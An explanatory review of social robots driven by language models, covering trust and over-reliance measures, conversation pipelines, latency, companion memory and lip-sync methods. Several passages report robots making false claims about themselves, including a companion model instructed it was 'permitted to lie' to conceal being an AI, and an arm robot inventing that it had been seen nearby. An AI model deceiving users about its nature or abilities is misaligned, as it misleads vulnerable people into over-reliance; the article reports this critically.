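# Social robots with language models and humanlike faces: effects on trust, engagement and over-reliance

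## What these robots are, and how trust in them is measured

A social robot is a physical robot built mainly to interact with people through speech, gaze, gesture or touch. Shops, schools, hospitals and care homes have tried them as receptionists, tutors and companions. Some are socially assistive robots, meant to help with care, therapy, rehabilitation or learning through interaction rather than by lifting or carrying. For most of the field's history, social robots spoke lines written in advance. Many now generate their replies with a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and some have faces whose lips move with the words.

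A robot that can talk about almost anything, and looks at the listener while it talks, may hold people's attention longer than a scripted one. It may also persuade them when it is wrong. Researchers have to test for these effects, and work out whether the conversation, the face or the body causes them, using robots that differ considerably.

### Three kinds of robot

Pepper, which SoftBank launched in 2014, is a white plastic humanoid about the height of a seven-year-old, with jointed arms, a wheeled base and a tablet on its chest. Its head turns and its eyes change colour, but the face is a rigid shell and the mouth does not move. Researchers have used it in many experiments, including some on how people respond to a robot's mistakes.

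Furhat is a robot head without arms or legs. A projector displays an animated face on the back of a translucent mask. Software can widen the eyes or narrow the mouth by changing a variable, so one robot can have many different faces (Barrow and Moore, 2025, *The Influence of Facial Features on the Perceived Trustworthiness of a Social Robot*).

Other engineers put motors under a soft silicone skin. The motors push and pull the skin to change the shape of the brows, cheeks and lips. A recent example is EMO, a robot head from Columbia University that learned its lip movements.

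Researchers use "embodiment" for the form a conversational system takes (text, voice, a figure on a screen or a physical robot) and "expressiveness" for the nonverbal signals it gives. Pepper has a substantial body but a face that shows little expression, while Furhat has an expressive face and little body. Any of these robots, whatever its hardware, can speak from a script, a hidden person's typing or a language model.

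### From scripts to language models

A scripted robot follows a tree of possible exchanges. It detects an expected answer, picks the matching branch and plays the next line. To study freer conversation, researchers had a hidden person control the robot, a method called Wizard of Oz. Language models now generate much of what robots say. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction in the Age of Large Language Models?*, found 86 studies that built a language model into a robot and tried it with users, most of them from 2024 and 2025. In one, a three-year project with people living with dementia, the researchers moved from a hidden operator to a robot running on a GPT model. Wang and colleagues counted simulated robots in virtual or augmented reality as well as physical ones. They ran their search in July 2025, so the models in those studies are old by now.

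The change is also less complete than it sounds, because a robot with open-ended speech may still have scripted gestures. *Botson* (Abu-raddaha, Bellaire and colleagues, 2026) describes a small 3D-printed robot built around GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The model writes a reply of about thirty words and attaches one of five labels, such as "happy" or "serious", which triggers a preset gesture.

### Trust, reliance and engagement

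Trust is a person's willingness to depend on the robot when something could go wrong. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes John Lee and Katrina See's definition as the dominant one. Lee and See define trust as an attitude in which a person expects an agent to help them towards a goal while they are uncertain and exposed to harm. Without that exposure, as when someone asks a robot for a joke, the person depends on the robot for hardly anything.

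Reliance is the act of following a robot's advice or leaving a task to it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) review 22 experiments on AI advice and argue for distinguishing trust from reliance, since each can occur without the other. A person may use a system they distrust because they have nothing better, or think highly of one mainly because it agrees with them. Over-reliance means following advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. A blunt warning not to believe the robot may well reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance.

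Engagement covers attention, participation and continued voluntary use. Researchers may count seconds of eye contact, words spoken, or days on which people return. High engagement in a first session is weak evidence of later engagement because of the novelty effect, a response to the robot's newness that fades with use. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, cites robot tutors that at first helped children learn more than ordinary teaching did, though this advantage had shrunk after three weeks.

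Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human traits, feelings or intentions to something that is not human. The evidence does not always support using it as a stand-in for trust. In *Talking body* (Haresamudram, Torre and colleagues, 2024), participants watched videos of a smart speaker or a humanoid robot, each with four voices ranging from less to more human. Body and voice both affected how humanlike the agent seemed, but neither significantly affected trust, whether the questionnaire covered qualities people look for in each other (competence, benevolence, integrity) or in a tool (functionality, helpfulness, reliability). Because participants only watched, trusting or distrusting the agent had no consequences for them.

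### Computers as social actors

The usual explanation for why people are polite to machines comes from Clifford Nass and his colleagues, who named it "computers are social actors" in the 1990s. Nass and Moon (2000) wrote in *Machines and Mindlessness* that people "mindlessly apply social rules" to computers, even though they know the machines have no feelings. The proposed reason is that people's quick social reactions evolved when only living creatures, mostly other people, gave praise or answered back, so people react to machines the same way without stopping to consider the difference.

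The best-known test examined whether people are polite to computers. In 1994, a desktop computer showed students facts about American culture, quizzed them, and then displayed praise for its own teaching. Students who evaluated the session on that same computer gave it an average score of 5.6, while those who used an identical computer in another room gave it 4.5. The first group seemed to be acting politely toward the computer that had taught them, but each group had only ten people.

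Heyselaar repeated the experiment in 2022 with 132 people and found a score of 5.7 in both groups. Heyselaar's explanation, which is the main criticism of the whole account, is that the social reaction to new technology wears off as people get used to it. If so, much of what researchers now observe with robots is temporary. Heyselaar acknowledges another possible explanation, that people today may assume all computers share data and so be polite on both machines. Both groups did score close to the polite group of 1994, which fits the second explanation, although comparing raw scores across three decades is unreliable.

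Experiments with text-only desktop computers are also weak evidence about robots. *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century* (Lombard and Xu, 2021) proposes that some cues are strong enough to trigger a social response on their own: a face, eye gaze, gesture, a human-sounding voice and a humanlike or animal-like shape. The computer in the politeness experiment had none of these, while a social robot may have all five. The paper ranks language use lower because its effect varies so much with the wording. Language models can now converse fluently, which is a good reason to revisit that ranking, but the original experiments help little with this. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) notes that they typically involved a single session with a computer that followed fixed rules, whereas current systems can adapt to a user and remember earlier conversations.

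Herbert Clark and Kerstin Fischer argue that people see a social robot as the depiction of a character, like a puppet or a ventriloquist's dummy, and aren't confused at all. Someone can scold a puppet without believing anything false about it. Stanford News' *New model seeks to explain how humans interact socially with robots* calls their view controversial. The disagreement matters for over-reliance because people who play along with a character need not accept its medical advice.

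### Calibrated trust

More trust is good only if the robot deserves it. Calibrated trust is trust that matches reliability, and a simple way to put a number on it is to compare how often people follow correct advice with how often they follow wrong advice:

calibrated trust = P(follow | advice correct) − P(follow | advice wrong)

The first term is the share of correct advice that people follow, and the second is the share of wrong advice they follow. A result of 1 means they follow all the correct advice and none of the wrong advice. A result of 0 means they follow both at the same rate, and a negative result means they follow wrong advice at a higher rate than correct advice.

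Two hypothetical robots each give 100 pieces of advice, 80 correct and 20 wrong, and receive the same score on a trust questionnaire.

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust rating (1 to 7) | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Correct advice followed | 72 of 80 (90%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Wrong advice followed | 4 of 20 (20%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Calibrated trust | 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70 | 0.90 − 0.90 = 0 |

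People follow robot A's advice selectively, but they follow robot B's advice whatever it is. The questionnaire doesn't detect this difference, and neither would an experiment in which the robots gave only correct advice.

Counting how often a person follows advice can also mislead. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) describes an experiment by Wang and Pynadath with an unreliable robot. Trust counted as appropriate when both the ratings and the share of decisions matching the robot's recommendation agreed with the robot's reliability. Suppose a robot is right 80 times in 100 and a person follows it 80 times. That person may have followed all 80 correct recommendations, which gives a score of 1, or 64 correct and 16 wrong ones, which is no better than picking at random and gives a score of 0.

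Researchers often report over-reliance and under-reliance separately, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) observes. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) defines over-reliance as the share of wrong advice that people switch to, and under-reliance as the share of correct advice that they don't switch to. Calibrated trust is 1 minus both rates. The rates count only cases in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's, because a robot hasn't misled someone who already believed the wrong answer it gives. This method requires people to commit to an answer before they hear the advice. They did so in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, but people who ask a robot a question at home rarely do.

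A score of 0 can also result from a sensible policy, such as always following a robot that is right 95% of the time when the user has no way to check its advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore distinguishes between the loss caused by relying too much or too little and the loss caused by failing to tell good advice from bad. The score captures the second kind. It should be read alongside how often the person follows advice overall, because someone who ignores all advice also scores 0.

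Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) found in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* that advice can become more persuasive without improving people's judgement. Their 240 participants judged used-car prices with help from an on-screen AI that was right 75% of the time. When the display showed that the AI's reading of the photographs agreed with its reading of the specifications, people followed the advice more, whether or not it was correct. The agreement looked like confirmation, but the experimenters had designed it to carry no information. A robot's steady gaze or well-timed nod could plausibly have the same effect.

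### Why the measures disagree

Ratings and behaviour do not always agree. Barrow and Moore measured both with 32 people, who each saw a Furhat robot display eight faces. Participants rated each face on five statements about trust, then decided how many tokens to give the robot in a Trust Game, where tokens given to a partner increase in number but the partner may keep them. Participants trusted faces with round eyes more than faces with narrow eyes on both measures. The particular combination of eye size and eye shape affected the ratings (p = 0.008) but had no detectable effect on the tokens (p = 0.69). Participants risked nothing by giving a rating and little by giving tokens, since the incentive was a chance at one of two £25 vouchers and nobody learned what the robot had returned.

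Measures of trust can also disagree because they are taken at different times. *Humans vs. Robots*, an experiment on pointing, tracked where people looked during the task and measured trust with a questionnaire afterwards. The trust scores were unrelated to people's use of the pointing cues. A questionnaire at the end collects one overall judgment of the encounter, whereas people's reliance on the robot can change from case to case.

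Behaviour is an ambiguous measure of trust. Two people can follow the same advice, one from confidence in the machine and the other despite doubts, and *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* notes that their decisions would look identical. People may also follow a robot's advice out of politeness. Handing a task over is more telling than reliance because it takes an active choice, whereas reliance may be completely passive, according to *Measurement of Trust in Automation*. These ambiguities are one reason researchers have turned to physiological measures such as brain activity, heart rate and skin conductance. These signals are continuous and hard to fake, but they also respond to effort, surprise and excitement, so a fast pulse beside a new robot could mean any of these. Behaviour has to be the main measure of over-reliance, because the harm comes from what people do.

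### What a hidden operator can show

The Wizard of Oz method began as an engineering tool. According to *Stop Pretending Social Robots Are Inevitable* (Thill, 2026), a hidden person stood in for the hardest part of an unfinished system, originally language understanding. Developers recorded the exchanges and gradually replaced the person with code, and the work was complete only when the system no longer needed the person. Thill argues that research on social robots has largely lost this purpose, and that researchers now use the hidden operator to act out scenarios no existing robot could manage. This is an opinion paper, but its criticism directly affects how the evidence should be read.

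Such a study can show how people react to a robot that behaves in a given way, provided they believe it acts by itself. The experimenter also has control, because an operator can give every participant the same wrong advice at the same point in the interaction. This is hard to do with a language model, which writes a new reply each time.

A study with a hidden operator cannot show how an autonomous robot would behave. The operator can understand an accent and repair a misunderstanding before anyone notices it. A language model may be given a misheard sentence, pause too long, or fluently state an invented fact. Suppose people follow 60% of the wrong advice they hear, and the robot is wrong 5% of the time. Then people will act on an error in 3 of every 100 pieces of advice. A study with a hidden operator can help estimate the 60%, but the 5% has to be measured on the working system. The 60%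 may also change once people have seen the kinds of mistakes that system makes.

The name of the robot in a study matters less than whether a language model produced its words, whether its face moved as it spoke, and whether its advice was ever wrong. Barrow and Moore used a robot head that can move its lips but held no conversation and gave no advice, so their result concerns only appearance. Abu-raddaha and colleagues' robot ran on a language model but had no moving face. Six people tried it on a crossword puzzle and rated its helpfulness, but the researchers did not record whether they followed its mistakes.

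## How a language model runs the robot's conversation

Most robots that converse through a language model run a chain of separate programs, which engineers call a cascaded pipeline. One program detects when the person has stopped talking, and another turns the recording into text. The language model writes a reply, and a speech synthesiser reads it aloud while other software moves the head or arms. Each step adds delay, and if the transcription is wrong, the model replies to something the person didn't say.

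### Knowing when the person has finished

The simplest way for a robot to decide that someone has finished speaking is to wait for a fixed length of silence. Abu-raddaha and colleagues' robot waits one second. The home robot for children in *ELLA* (2026) waits 1.5 seconds, or half a second if another program judges the sentence complete. If the wait is too short, the robot interrupts a person who pauses after the first word of "So ... do you have any favourite movies?", but a longer wait slows every exchange. People can leave gaps as brief as 0.2 seconds because they predict the end of each other's sentences.

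In *Applying General Turn-taking Models to Conversational Human-Robot Interaction*, Skantze and Irfan (2025) used two predictors trained on human conversations to help a Furhat robot with moving lips judge when to speak. One estimates from the words so far how likely it is that the turn is complete, and the other predicts from the sound alone who will be talking over the next two seconds. Ideally, a person can then pause mid-thought for up to three seconds without being interrupted, yet get an answer half a second after finishing a question. The robot also drafted replies while the person was still talking and discarded those that no longer fitted.

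Thirty-nine adults each talked for seven minutes to this version and seven minutes to a standard one that waited for silence. The median delay was 1.5 seconds with the predictive version and 2.7 seconds with the standard one. Participants marked on the recordings where the robot had not let them speak, and these interruptions fell from 16.6% of the standard version's turns to 6.9% of the predictive version's. Twenty-seven people preferred the predictive version, although they did not rate it as significantly quicker. Timing may not fully explain the preference, because people could interrupt the predictive version but not the standard one, and some disliked the red light that the standard one showed when it wasn't listening.

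### What the model receives

The speech recognition system in *Ludi 0.1* (2026) transcribes a ten-second recording in about 95 milliseconds. Accuracy is a bigger problem than speed. *Designing Social Robots with LLMs for Engaging Human Interaction* (Pinto-Bernal, Biondina and Belpaeme, 2025) compared a Pepper robot's transcripts with human corrections and found that the transcripts were about 85% accurate for young adults, and less accurate for accents and dialects such as Flemish. The language model often inferred the meaning from context anyway, which keeps the conversation going but can hide the transcription errors.

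Speech recognisers can even produce words when no one has spoken. On the TIAGo robot that Pozzi, Nasato and colleagues (2026) describe in *Personalization and Generative Dialogue in Social Robotics for Eldercare*, the recogniser sometimes transcribed silence as a short stock phrase, so the researchers compiled a list of phrases for the software to ignore. They also told the language model that its input might contain errors and to ask people to repeat anything unclear.

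The transcript then goes into the prompt, the text that the model receives with each request. The model keeps nothing between requests, so the prompt must include the robot's role, the conversation so far and anything the robot should remember about the person. Pinto-Bernal and colleagues had the model summarise each session, saved the summary in the person's profile and added it to later prompts. When a conversation grew too long for the prompt, a summary replaced the earlier turns. If a summary contains an error, the robot may later repeat it as a memory.

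Sensor data can go into the prompt too. In *Evaluating Efficiency and Engagement in Scripted and LLM-Enhanced Human-Robot Interactions* (2025), the model behind NAO, a small humanoid robot, received information about where the participant was looking. Without such input, the only information a model gets about the room is what people say about it.

### The reply and how the robot delivers it

Language models tend to write replies that are too long for spoken conversation. Abu-raddaha and colleagues limited replies to about 30 words, whereas Pozzi and colleagues' prompt allowed 500, which would take over three minutes to speak. About 60% of the young adults in Pinto-Bernal and colleagues' study found some replies too long.

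A safety filter, if there is one, belongs between the model and the voice, where it can check the text for biased or dangerous content before the robot speaks. Okafuji, Inoue and Ohira (2026), in *Low-Latency Turn-Taking via Context-Aware Preface Generation in a Real-World Dialogue Robot*, give control over safety as one reason practical systems still use the pipeline. To save time, however, many robots start speaking the first sentence while the model is still writing the rest, so no filter can check the whole reply before the robot begins. Often the only safeguard is an instruction in the prompt, and many prompts don't have one. Ashok, Babel and colleagues (2026), in *Why did My Robot Just Change Personality?*, examined the prompts of ten robot studies and found explicit ethical constraints in three.

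Speech synthesis took about a second on Skantze and Irfan's robot. A good reply can still fail if the voice is unclear. Eight of the 18 older adults who talked to TIAGo said its speech was sometimes hard to understand.

The model usually chooses gestures from a set that engineers have prepared. *ELLA*'s model writes a plan that pairs each utterance with a facial expression and a gesture from a fixed library. Wang and colleagues found several systems that divide the work this way, because rules can carry out a movement faster than a model can generate one. Skantze and Irfan used a separate request to have the model add facial expressions to a reply, so that choosing them did not delay the speech. If the model chooses badly, the robot's movements contradict its words. One of Abu-raddaha and colleagues' six testers could not always tell what a gesture meant.

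### How long people wait

People prefer an agent to answer within about a second, according to research cited in *Behavioral and Symbolic Fillers as Delay Mitigation for Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025), but few of these robots respond that quickly.

| Robot | Version or users | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|
| Furhat (Skantze and Irfan) | predictive turn-taking | 1.5 s (median) |
| Furhat (Skantze and Irfan) | silence rule | 2.7 s (median) |
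| Shopping-mall guide (Okafuji and colleagues) | no filler words | 2.5 s (mean) |
| Pepper (Pinto-Bernal and colleagues) | older adults | 6.9 s (mean) |
| Pepper (Pinto-Bernal and colleagues) | young adults | 9.0 s (mean) |
| TIAGo (Pozzi and colleagues) | script | 9.7 s (mean) |
| TIAGo (Pozzi and colleagues) | language model | 12.6 s (mean) |

The researchers did not all measure delay in the same way, so small differences mean little. But on the TIAGo robot, the language model was not the main cause of the delay. The scripted version, which used no model, took 9.7 seconds, about three quarters of the 12.6 seconds the robot took with one. To avoid interrupting people, the software in both versions waited for two empty transcripts in a row before it treated a turn as finished, which added to the delay.

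*Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) reviews studies finding that long silences make people uncomfortable and that some assume the system has broken down. A robot can fill the silence by saying something while it prepares its answer. Okafuji and colleagues tried this over three weekdays in January 2026 with a robot that gave directions in a Japanese shopping mall. Before answering, the robot said nothing, a fixed phrase such as "I see", or a few words that a model had chosen to suit the request. Someone who mentioned McDonald's, for example, might hear "The burger shop, ..." before the directions. To limit the harm from a wrong guess, the model's openings could not include new facts, suggestions or strong agreement.

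The average delay before the first sound fell from 2.45 seconds to 0.94 with a fixed filler and 1.15 with a tailored one. The tailored filler left a shorter gap before the real answer, 0.43 seconds compared with 0.74, but it went wrong in 20 of 251 cases. For example, when a visitor asked where the clothes shop Uniqlo was, the robot asked whether they were looking for something. Visitors' ratings did not differ significantly between the three versions, but with only 30 questionnaires for each, the study could easily have missed a difference.

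Another approach is to start working on the reply before the person stops speaking. Udupa, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Endpoint Anticipation for Low-Latency Spoken Dialogue*, predicted the end of a turn up to 2.56 seconds ahead. This saved about half a second on average but required 28% more computation.

A speech-to-speech model replaces much of the chain by taking in sound and producing sound directly. It can respond to a hesitant or irritated tone, which a transcript leaves out. *A Framework for Low-Latency, LLM-driven Multimodal Interaction on the Pepper Robot* (2026) describes a Pepper that works this way. But Pepper's hardware cannot subtract the robot's own voice from what it hears, so the software mutes the microphone while the robot talks, and people have to tap the robot's tablet to interrupt.

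Speed may also reduce the quality of answers. Mai and Liang (2026), in *RelayS2S*, report that speech-to-speech models give weaker answers than a pipeline, and they combine the two by having a fast model begin the sentence and a stronger one finish it. Fast models can also start speaking too soon. In tests for *SPEARBench* (2026), most never interrupted the speaker, but OpenAI's GPT-realtime-2 did so in 23.6% of dialogues, for about 0.4 seconds on average.

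### Scripted and generated dialogue on the same robot

Pozzi and colleagues tested whether a language model makes a robot more engaging than a script does. They used TIAGo, a robot with a wheeled base, one arm and a head that turns, but no moving face. Eighteen adults under 30 and 18 older adults, whose average age was 76, each had three five-minute conversations with it in random order. In one, the robot followed a script. In another, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the replies. In the third, the same model also received a profile of the person that covered age, education, work, interests and personality test results.

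The robot followed a crude script, playing its next line regardless of what people said. Each line opened with an all-purpose "I see" or "Oh, cool" and ended with a question. After each conversation, participants answered 25 questions adapted from the Almere model, a questionnaire about older people's acceptance of assistive robots. Its topics include trust, enjoyment, usefulness, sociability and intention to use the robot.

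The type of dialogue had no significant overall effect on the ratings (p = 0.23), but its effect differed between the age groups (p = 0.005). Younger people tended to rate the scripted robot as less sociable, adaptive and useful, while older people did not. No difference between any two versions remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The profile steered the conversation towards people's interests but had no clear effect on the ratings. Some participants said in interviews that they had noticed a difference between the scripted and generated conversations, yet they gave both similar scores.

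With 18 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. The generated replies also took about three seconds longer to arrive, and the robot read everything out in the same poor voice, which may have reduced the model's advantage. The researchers ran the sessions in May 2024, with a model that is now long out of date. Both age groups reported fairly high trust in the robot that used the model, but their trust in a robot that processed nothing they said was not significantly lower. A trust rating after five minutes is therefore poor evidence that a robot understood what people said.

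In *Gaze-supported Large Language Model Framework for Bi-directional Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), a robot used either a script or a language model to give spoken instructions while pointing at objects. People found the two versions about equally usable. The only significant difference was that they felt more confident with the language model (5.6 against 4.4, p = 0.039). They complained that the script was repetitive and that the model caused delays and gave inappropriate answers.

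Using a larger model may not help much in a short chat. In *Diminishing Returns of Intelligence* (Volf and Frederiksen, 2026), 19 people talked for two minutes each to three animated faces on a laptop, which used models with 4, 8 and 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). People showed no significant preference for the largest model, though frequent users of AI seemed more sensitive to the difference. The result might differ in a long conversation or with a difficult request, because two minutes of small talk reveals little of a better model's advantages.

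Instructions and checks may matter more than the model's size in a robot's conversation. *More than Chit-Chat* (2024) reports that unmodified ChatGPT 3.5 was inadequate for small talk on Jibo, a tabletop robot. A version that checked the model's replies against its instructions and sent corrections back to the model sounded more natural.

### A companion that remembers

Pinto-Bernal and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to run a Pepper robot designed as a companion for isolated older people. They first tried it with 43 adults aged 25 to 35, who each had two to four conversations of about nine minutes. Pepper interrupted in 40% of exchanges, often because it treated a pause as the end of the speaker's turn. About 70% of participants raised concerns about delays and disruptions, but 86% were satisfied with what the robot said.

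The researchers then shortened the replies, had the robot start speaking before the model finished writing, and set the silence threshold to suit each person, typically at about 1.8 seconds. Seven people aged 73 to 88 talked to this version twice, usually at home. Interruptions averaged 13%, and all seven people had fewer in their second session. The improvement may have come partly from the new settings and partly from people learning the robot's rhythm. The older participants generally tolerated the seven-second delays, and one said the slower pace was understandable in a robot.

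About a third of the young adults said that Pepper's references to details from earlier conversations, such as a pet or a recent trip, made it seem attentive. All seven older participants described the robot as comforting, and they often said that its memory made the conversation feel human. Pinto-Bernal and colleagues conclude that memory increased trust, but nobody talked to a version without memory, so the study cannot separate the effect of memory from that of the warm voice or the novelty. The older participants were also recruited through informal contacts and had a researcher in the room, which may have made them describe the robot more favorably. *Not Forgotten* (2026), about a robot head with a similar memory, leaves open whether people find such a robot warmer and more trustworthy or feel that it is watching them.

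The robot occasionally made vague or contradictory statements. Pinto-Bernal and colleagues call these rare but give no count, so the study does not show how often such a companion invents facts. They also list "I am an AI" among its hallucinations, the usual term for things a model makes up, although the statement was true. They were concerned that it spoiled the illusion of a social companion, so they told the model that it was "permitted to lie" to avoid revealing that it was an AI language model.

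### Small talk with a robot arm

*See You Later, Alligator* (Pineda, Brown and Huang, 2025) tested whether conversation could build rapport with a robot that has no face. Fifty-eight people, mostly students and university staff, built a structure from plastic pipes and had to request some of the pipes from an industrial robot arm. For half of them, the arm only confirmed requests. For the other half, it also made small talk written by GPT-4o, including a question after every second request. The researchers had excluded five other volunteers because the speech recogniser worked poorly with their accents, so the results leave out some of the people such a robot serves worst.

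People who heard small talk reported much more rapport (p < 0.001). All 29 of them replied to it, and 19 kept chatting after receiving the last pipe. They took longer to finish the task because they spent more time idle, but their active working time didn't increase. They were not significantly less bored or more willing to work with the robot again. The study compared small talk with no small talk, so it doesn't show that the conversation required a language model. The robot also gave no advice that people could follow or reject.

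Some people also felt obliged to reply. One wanted to finish the task but kept answering, and another felt bad about stopping because the robot went on asking questions. The researchers had programmed the robot never to end a conversation itself, so this pressure came partly from their design.

### When the robot makes false claims about itself

One participant asked the arm whether it was the robot they saw when walking past a nearby archway. It answered, "Yes, that's likely me. I'm often around here." The model had no information about where the archway was. Its prompt contained a few fun facts about the robot and an instruction to make up more, so it may have made up this plausible answer.

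Few people would believe the same sentence from a chatbot on a phone. But a robot has a body and a location, so its false claims about what it has seen, remembers or can do are harder to spot. Pepper's appearance similarly led some participants to assume that it could perform physical actions beyond its abilities. When one older adult asked it to sing, it recited the lyrics instead.

False claims about what the robot can do can cause over-reliance even if everything else it says is correct. Suppose an older man asks his robot whether it would notice if he fell, and the model says yes even though the robot has no fall detector. He may then stop wearing his alarm.

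Ashok and colleagues trace the robots' false claims to missing information in the prompt. Nine of the ten prompts they examined gave the robot an identity, but none described what the robot could sense, how it could move or what information it could look up. None had the robot disclose that it used a language model. The prompts were a selected sample, so these proportions may not hold for the whole field. The researchers propose a standard prompt with a section that lists the robot's sensors, memory, mobility and internet access, but they have not yet tested whether it reduces false claims.

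## How a robot's face is made to move with its speech

After the speech synthesiser has turned a reply into sound, a robot with a movable mouth has to match its lips to that sound. Engineers call this lip synchronisation. If the mouth forms one sound while the voice makes another, listeners may hear a sound the voice never made, an illusion psychologists call the McGurk effect. Accurate lip movement makes speech easier to follow in a noisy room. Li, Huang and Li (2026), in *Realistic Lip Motion Generation Based on 3D Dynamic Viseme and Coarticulation Modeling*, cite research in which seeing the speaker's lips helped about as much as turning the noise down by 15 decibels.

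### Visemes

A viseme is the visible mouth shape of one or more speech sounds. "Bat", "pat" and "mat" sound different but begin with the same viseme, because the lips are closed at the start of all three. Many other differences between sounds come from the tongue, which viewers can hardly see, so a language has far fewer visemes than sounds. Li and colleagues sort about 60 Chinese consonants and vowel combinations into 14 visemes, with "b", "p" and "m" sharing one.

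These three sounds expose a badly timed mouth because the lips have to meet completely and then part at the right moment. An "a" still looks like an "a" if the robot opens its mouth slightly too wide, but a "b" looks wrong if there is a gap between the lips. The closure is also very short, because the opening consonant usually takes up less than a fifth of a Chinese syllable. In a 250-millisecond syllable, that is under 50 milliseconds, or little more than one frame of animation at 25 frames per second. A motor that needs longer to bring two silicone lips together will start to open them before they have touched.

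### Screens, loudness and hand-made rules

Some robots avoid the delay of slow motors by showing an animated mouth. *eBear* (2015) describes a bear-like robot that was given a small screen for a mouth because mechanical lips usually could not keep up with fast speech. Furhat has a projected face, which *Machine Learning and Social Robotics for Detecting Early Signs of Dementia* (2017) describes as quieter than motorised heads and fast enough for accurate lip synchronisation. *FurChat* (2023) combined this face with replies from GPT-3.5, so robots had both a language model and an animated face well before the latest motorised heads appeared.

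Even a drawn mouth can fail to show the closed lips of a "b" if the closure falls between two frames. *ExpressionBot* (2015) and *eBear* both start the mouth shape early, during the brief silence before the lips release the sound, so that at least one frame is more likely to show closed lips.

Newer systems animate the whole face from the speech audio. In *Talk, Render, Act*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a digital face to the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with no expressive face of its own. The audio the robot plays also drives the animation, and over 12 test replies the face began to move an average of 37.5 milliseconds after the voice, or about one frame. This shows that the face starts on time, but not that each mouth shape is right.

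Many motorised faces use a much cruder method, opening the jaw in proportion to the loudness of the voice. This needs one motor and almost no computation. But loudness is a poor guide to mouth shape, since people can hum a loud "mmm" with their lips closed. A jaw by itself also cannot round the lips for "oo".

Hand-made rules do better. The software works out when each sound occurs, looks up its viseme and moves the mouth from one viseme to the next. Li and colleagues recorded people repeating Chinese sounds in front of an iPhone's depth camera and stored each viseme as a short movement instead of a still pose. For a syllable with one consonant and one vowel, the software blends the two movements:

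mouth shape = (1 − w) × consonant + w × vowel

w = ((1 − cos πτ) / 2)^0.7

Here τ runs from 0 at the start of the syllable to 1 at the end. When τ is 0.2, the consonant's sound has usually ended, but w is only about 0.19, so the consonant still makes up about 80% of the blend. This gives the motors time to close the lips. The blend also imitates coarticulation, the overlap between neighbouring sounds in human speech. For example, people saying "tu" start rounding their lips for the "u" while still pronouncing the "t".

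The researchers compared the calculated jaw movements with those of a person reading the same four sentences. On a sentence full of "b", "p" and "m", the correlation was −0.03 with still poses and 0.60 with the full method, which also smooths the movement and adjusts it for loudness. The researchers measured how far the jaw opened, not whether the lips met, and they report no ratings from viewers. The method stops the mouth when the sound stops, whereas a person's mouth keeps moving briefly after the last word.

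Engineers can inspect a rule and correct it, which is hard to do with a neural network. But someone has to record the visemes for each language and tune them for each robot, and more data does not by itself improve the rules. These limits are the main argument for having the robot learn the movements.

### How EMO learned to move its lips

Columbia's Creative Machines Lab presented the robot EMO in 2024. *Robot, can you say 'Cheese'?* (Evarts, 2024) describes a face with 26 motors and a camera in each pupil. EMO could predict a person's smile about 840 milliseconds in advance and smile at the same time as the person. It did not yet hold conversations, and the researchers were still working on adding a language model.

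The lab turned to speech in Hu, Lin and colleagues (2026), *Learning realistic lip motions for humanoid face robots*. The new mouth has ten degrees of freedom, or independent ways to move: four for the corners of the lips, three for the upper lip, two for the lower lip and one for the jaw. Rigid connectors push and pull the skin, while the cables in many earlier faces could only pull it. This lets the lips pucker and press together, and the researchers designed them to form 12 visemes that cover the sounds of English.

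To learn what its motors did, the robot first made random facial movements in front of a camera. This produced 20,000 video frames, each paired with the motor command behind it:

recorded data = (image Xₜ, command Aₜ) for every frame t

The robot also needed an example of its own face speaking. The researchers had a speech synthesiser read a text aloud, then used a program called Wav2Lip to alter the footage of the robot so that its mouth appeared to say the words. This synthetic video shows how the robot should look at each moment, but it doesn't contain the motor commands needed to produce that look. Columbia Engineering's announcement, *A Robot Learns to Lip Sync* (2026), says that the robot learned from hours of YouTube videos of people. The paper describes only the synthetic video of the robot's own face, so any influence from human footage came indirectly, through programs such as Wav2Lip.

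The next step was to find a command for each synthetic frame. Comparing images pixel by pixel works badly, so Hu and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. It reduces every frame, real or synthetic, to a code of 16 numbers:

L = encoder(real frame)

L′ = encoder(synthetic frame)

For each synthetic frame, the software searches the recorded frames for the one with the closest code and copies its motor command:

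best match = the recorded frame i with the smallest distance ‖L′ₜ − Lᵢ‖

The researchers added random noise to vary the data and repeated the matching. After four rounds, the movements in the set were close to those of speech.

If the software chose each command separately, the lips could jitter from frame to frame. A transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies language models, therefore smooths the sequence. It receives the last two motor commands and the codes of the current and next target frames, and predicts the next two commands:

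(Aₜ₋₂, Aₜ₋₁, Lₜ, Lₜ₊₁) → (Aₜ, Aₜ₊₁)

Training a network means reducing a number called the loss, which measures its mistakes. The main part of the loss here is the average difference between the target command A and the predicted command Â:

average error = mean of |A − Â|

This average treats a lip that stops just short of closing as a tiny mistake, although viewers notice it at once. Hu and colleagues therefore added a second term for the three motors that close the mouth:

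closure error = k₀ Σ max(0, Â − A) for the upper lip + k₁ Σ max(0, A − Â) for the lower lip + k₂ Σ max(0, A − Â) for the jaw

total loss = average error + λ × closure error

The constants k₀, k₁, k₂ and λ set the weight of each part. Because max(0, …) ignores negative values, the extra penalty applies in only one direction, so the network is penalized more for leaving the lips apart than for pressing them too tightly. The subtraction is reversed for the upper lip, presumably because it moves down to close the mouth while the lower lip and jaw move up.

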